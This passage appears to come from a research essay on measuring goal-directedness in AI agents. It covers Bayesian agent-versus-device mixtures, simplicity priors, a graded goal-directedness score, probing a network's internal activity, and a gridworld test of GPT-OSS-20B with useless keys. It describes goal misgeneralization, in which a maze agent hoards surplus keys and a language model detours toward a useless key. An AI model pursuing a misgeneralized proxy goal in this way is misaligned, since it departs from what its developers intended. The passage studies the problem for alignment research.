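p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d), summed over all devices d

Here p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with goal R would take that path, and η_agt(R) is how plausible the goal seemed before anyone saw the path. The second line gives the corresponding average for devices. Langosco and colleagues call these averages the agent mixture and the device mixture. A policy counts as goal-directed if, on average over its paths, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ).

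The same quantities show which goal the agent seems to have. The probability of a goal after seeing the path, called the posterior, is proportional to

p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

Suppose an agent takes a path that is 20 times as probable if it wants keys as if it wants chests. If both goals seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it wants keys becomes 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If that probability started at 10 per cent, it rises to about 69 per cent.

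Langosco and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of path through a grid. In the one meant to show goal misgeneralization, the traveller heads for the square where the goal used to be. They give the results as negative logarithms of probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation. For this path the agent mixture scores 14.1 and the device mixture 30. The probabilities themselves are e^−14.1, or about 1 in 1.3 million, and e^−30, or about 1 in 11 trillion. Both are tiny because any particular long path is improbable, and what matters is their ratio:

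e^(30 − 14.1) = e^15.9 ≈ 8 million

The path is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device hypothesis, so if agent and device were equally likely beforehand, the path almost certainly came from an agent.

A script, not a trained network, drew that path in a plain navigation grid without keys or chests. Langosco and colleagues never applied the method to the keys agent. They say the method is hard to use more widely because useful priors over goals are difficult to define and the calculation soon becomes too large.

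For the keys agent, the priors could decide the result. Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat, which is about as easy to describe as a device ("if it's too cold, start heating") as an agent that wants the room at a certain temperature. A rule for fetching keys is similar. The device description "go to the nearest key" and the agent description "wants keys soon" predict nearly the same moves in most mazes.

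One prior that Orseau and colleagues consider halves a candidate's plausibility for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the agent description takes 25 bits and the device description takes 30, the agent starts out 2⁵, or 32, times as plausible, and observing a path that both predict equally well doesn't change that ratio. They point out that a related prior, which takes computing time into account, can penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent. To correct this, they suggest counting the length of an agent's description twice. If we did that here and changed nothing else, the agent description would count as 50 bits, and the device would become about a million times as plausible as the agent, even though the key-fetching agent's behaviour would be the same.

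By this method, a system that only reacts to inputs can also count as an agent rather than a device. Orseau and colleagues mention the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo. It played at a high level even without search, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. The keys agent's network might count as an agent for the same reason, although that wouldn't show that it contains a desire for keys.

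### Newer measures of goal-directedness

The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives degrees instead of a choice between two kinds. The score is how much better a given goal predicts the agent's actions than chance does. In the simplest example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction from the goal "get the cheese" is then also 80 per cent, and the score is

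0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, and one that ignores it scores 0.

This measure would make a good version of Barnett's test, because it allows for an agent that pursues its goal clumsily. An experimenter could score the trained agent once for keys and once for chests, using the same set of mazes for both because larger problems allow higher scores. Multiplying every reward by the same number wouldn't change the scores. A system provably scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, so the agent would score 0 for chests when they are walled off. If its movements there were still far from random, some other goal would have to explain them.

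The measure can mislead in mazes designed to make a simple rule fail, because it gives the maximum score for consistently doing the worst thing as well as the best, since both are equally unlikely to happen by chance. In the maze with one key to the west and five to the east, treated as a single choice, a nearest-key rule always goes the wrong way for an agent that wants keys soon, yet it would score 0.69 for that goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions that this could be fixed by making the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

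Arghal and colleagues describe another measure, published by Everitt and others in 2025, that accounts for an agent's capabilities. They also cite a result showing that an experimenter who can design the environments can in principle identify an agent's goal from behaviour alone, which is encouraging for gridworlds. But the result assumes that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and an agent that chases pictures of keys doesn't meet that assumption.

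Rajcic and Søgaard doubt all such measures and recommend studying how goal-directedness emerges in simulations instead. But an experimenter can test whether the keys agent stops at four keys without settling what a goal is.

### Reading the network

Examining the network's internal numbers may separate explanations that fit the agent's behaviour equally well. The work on the cheese-seeking agent's channels has already led to a forum post, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which studies an agent trained in ordinary Heist, a game with keys. This is a natural starting point, but every key in that game has a lock to open, so there are no surplus keys to study.

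In keys and chests, an experimenter could test whether the network compares the number of keys with the number of chests. If some channels track how many keys the agent holds, the experimenter could change them to represent five keys instead of one while keeping the maze the same. If the agent is then less drawn to the next key, the network adjusts the value of keys to how many the agent has. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, a fixed weight on keys or a nearest-key rule becomes more likely.

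The critic can't replace this kind of evidence. In CoinRun, the critic and the policy differed on the end wall, so inferring the agent's goal from one would have given a different answer than inferring it from the other.

Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, that recovered roughly where the agent and its goal were in a gridworld from a language model's internal activity. But when the researchers replaced the activity in a single layer with activity from a run where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere, the model's chosen move did not change in any of 456 attempts. It always changed when they replaced the activity in every layer at once.

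A check by Arghal and colleagues suggests a way to test whether an agent is mistaken about its situation. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent would have been right in the grid that their probes read out. Applied to the keys agent, the same check would show whether its detours make sense given the chests it registers. We would expect them to if the agent wanted chests and misjudged how many were left.

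The 57.9 per cent figure needs some caution. The model's choices matched the real grid on about 87 per cent of all moves, compared with 82.5 per cent for the decoded grid. Some wrong moves will also look right on any inaccurate map by chance. A fair test would include maps with random errors of the same size, to see how many wrong moves would look right on them.

### A language model and a useless key

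Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, with useless keys. The model received the whole grid as text, with a letter or symbol for each cell, and chose one step at a time. They told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, and ran it about 100 times in each kind of grid, with a limit of 30 steps.

| Grid | Use of the key | Runs that took the key | Runs that reached the goal |
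| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked door in the way | Opens the door | 100% | 100% |
| No door | None | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | None | 67.3% | 71.4% |
| The same two routes, no key | – | – | 75.5% |

The model fetched the key every time it needed one, so it could pursue a means to an end. In the grid without a door, the useless key had only a weak effect. About 97 per cent of the model's moves there were optimal, and three quarters of the wrong ones went towards the key, which is roughly 2 per cent of all moves.

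The result from the grid with two routes is hard to interpret. The routes are equally short, so taking the key doesn't lengthen the path, and a model with no preference might take it about half the time. This model took it 67.3 per cent of the time, but it might favour that side of the grid even without a key. To check, we would need to know how often it took the same route when there was no key, which Arghal and colleagues don't report. The success rate was lower with the key by about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be chance.

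Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the task in the prompt conflicts with associations the language model acquired in training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. The maze agent collected surplus keys for a very different reason. It learned about keys only by opening chests for reward, in the same game where it later took too many. The language model applied what it had learned about keys elsewhere to a grid where they had never earned it a reward.

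The prompt is another possible explanation. It included rules that a key can unlock doors, that the model must pick up the key before it can open one, and that it should go to the key first if a door blocks the way. These rules alone might draw the model towards a key, without any influence from video games. One test is to run the same grids with the rules about keys and doors removed, and again with a meaningless symbol in place of the key. If the pull disappears without the rules, the prompt caused it. If it remains without the rules but disappears with the meaningless symbol, the association with keys is the better explanation.
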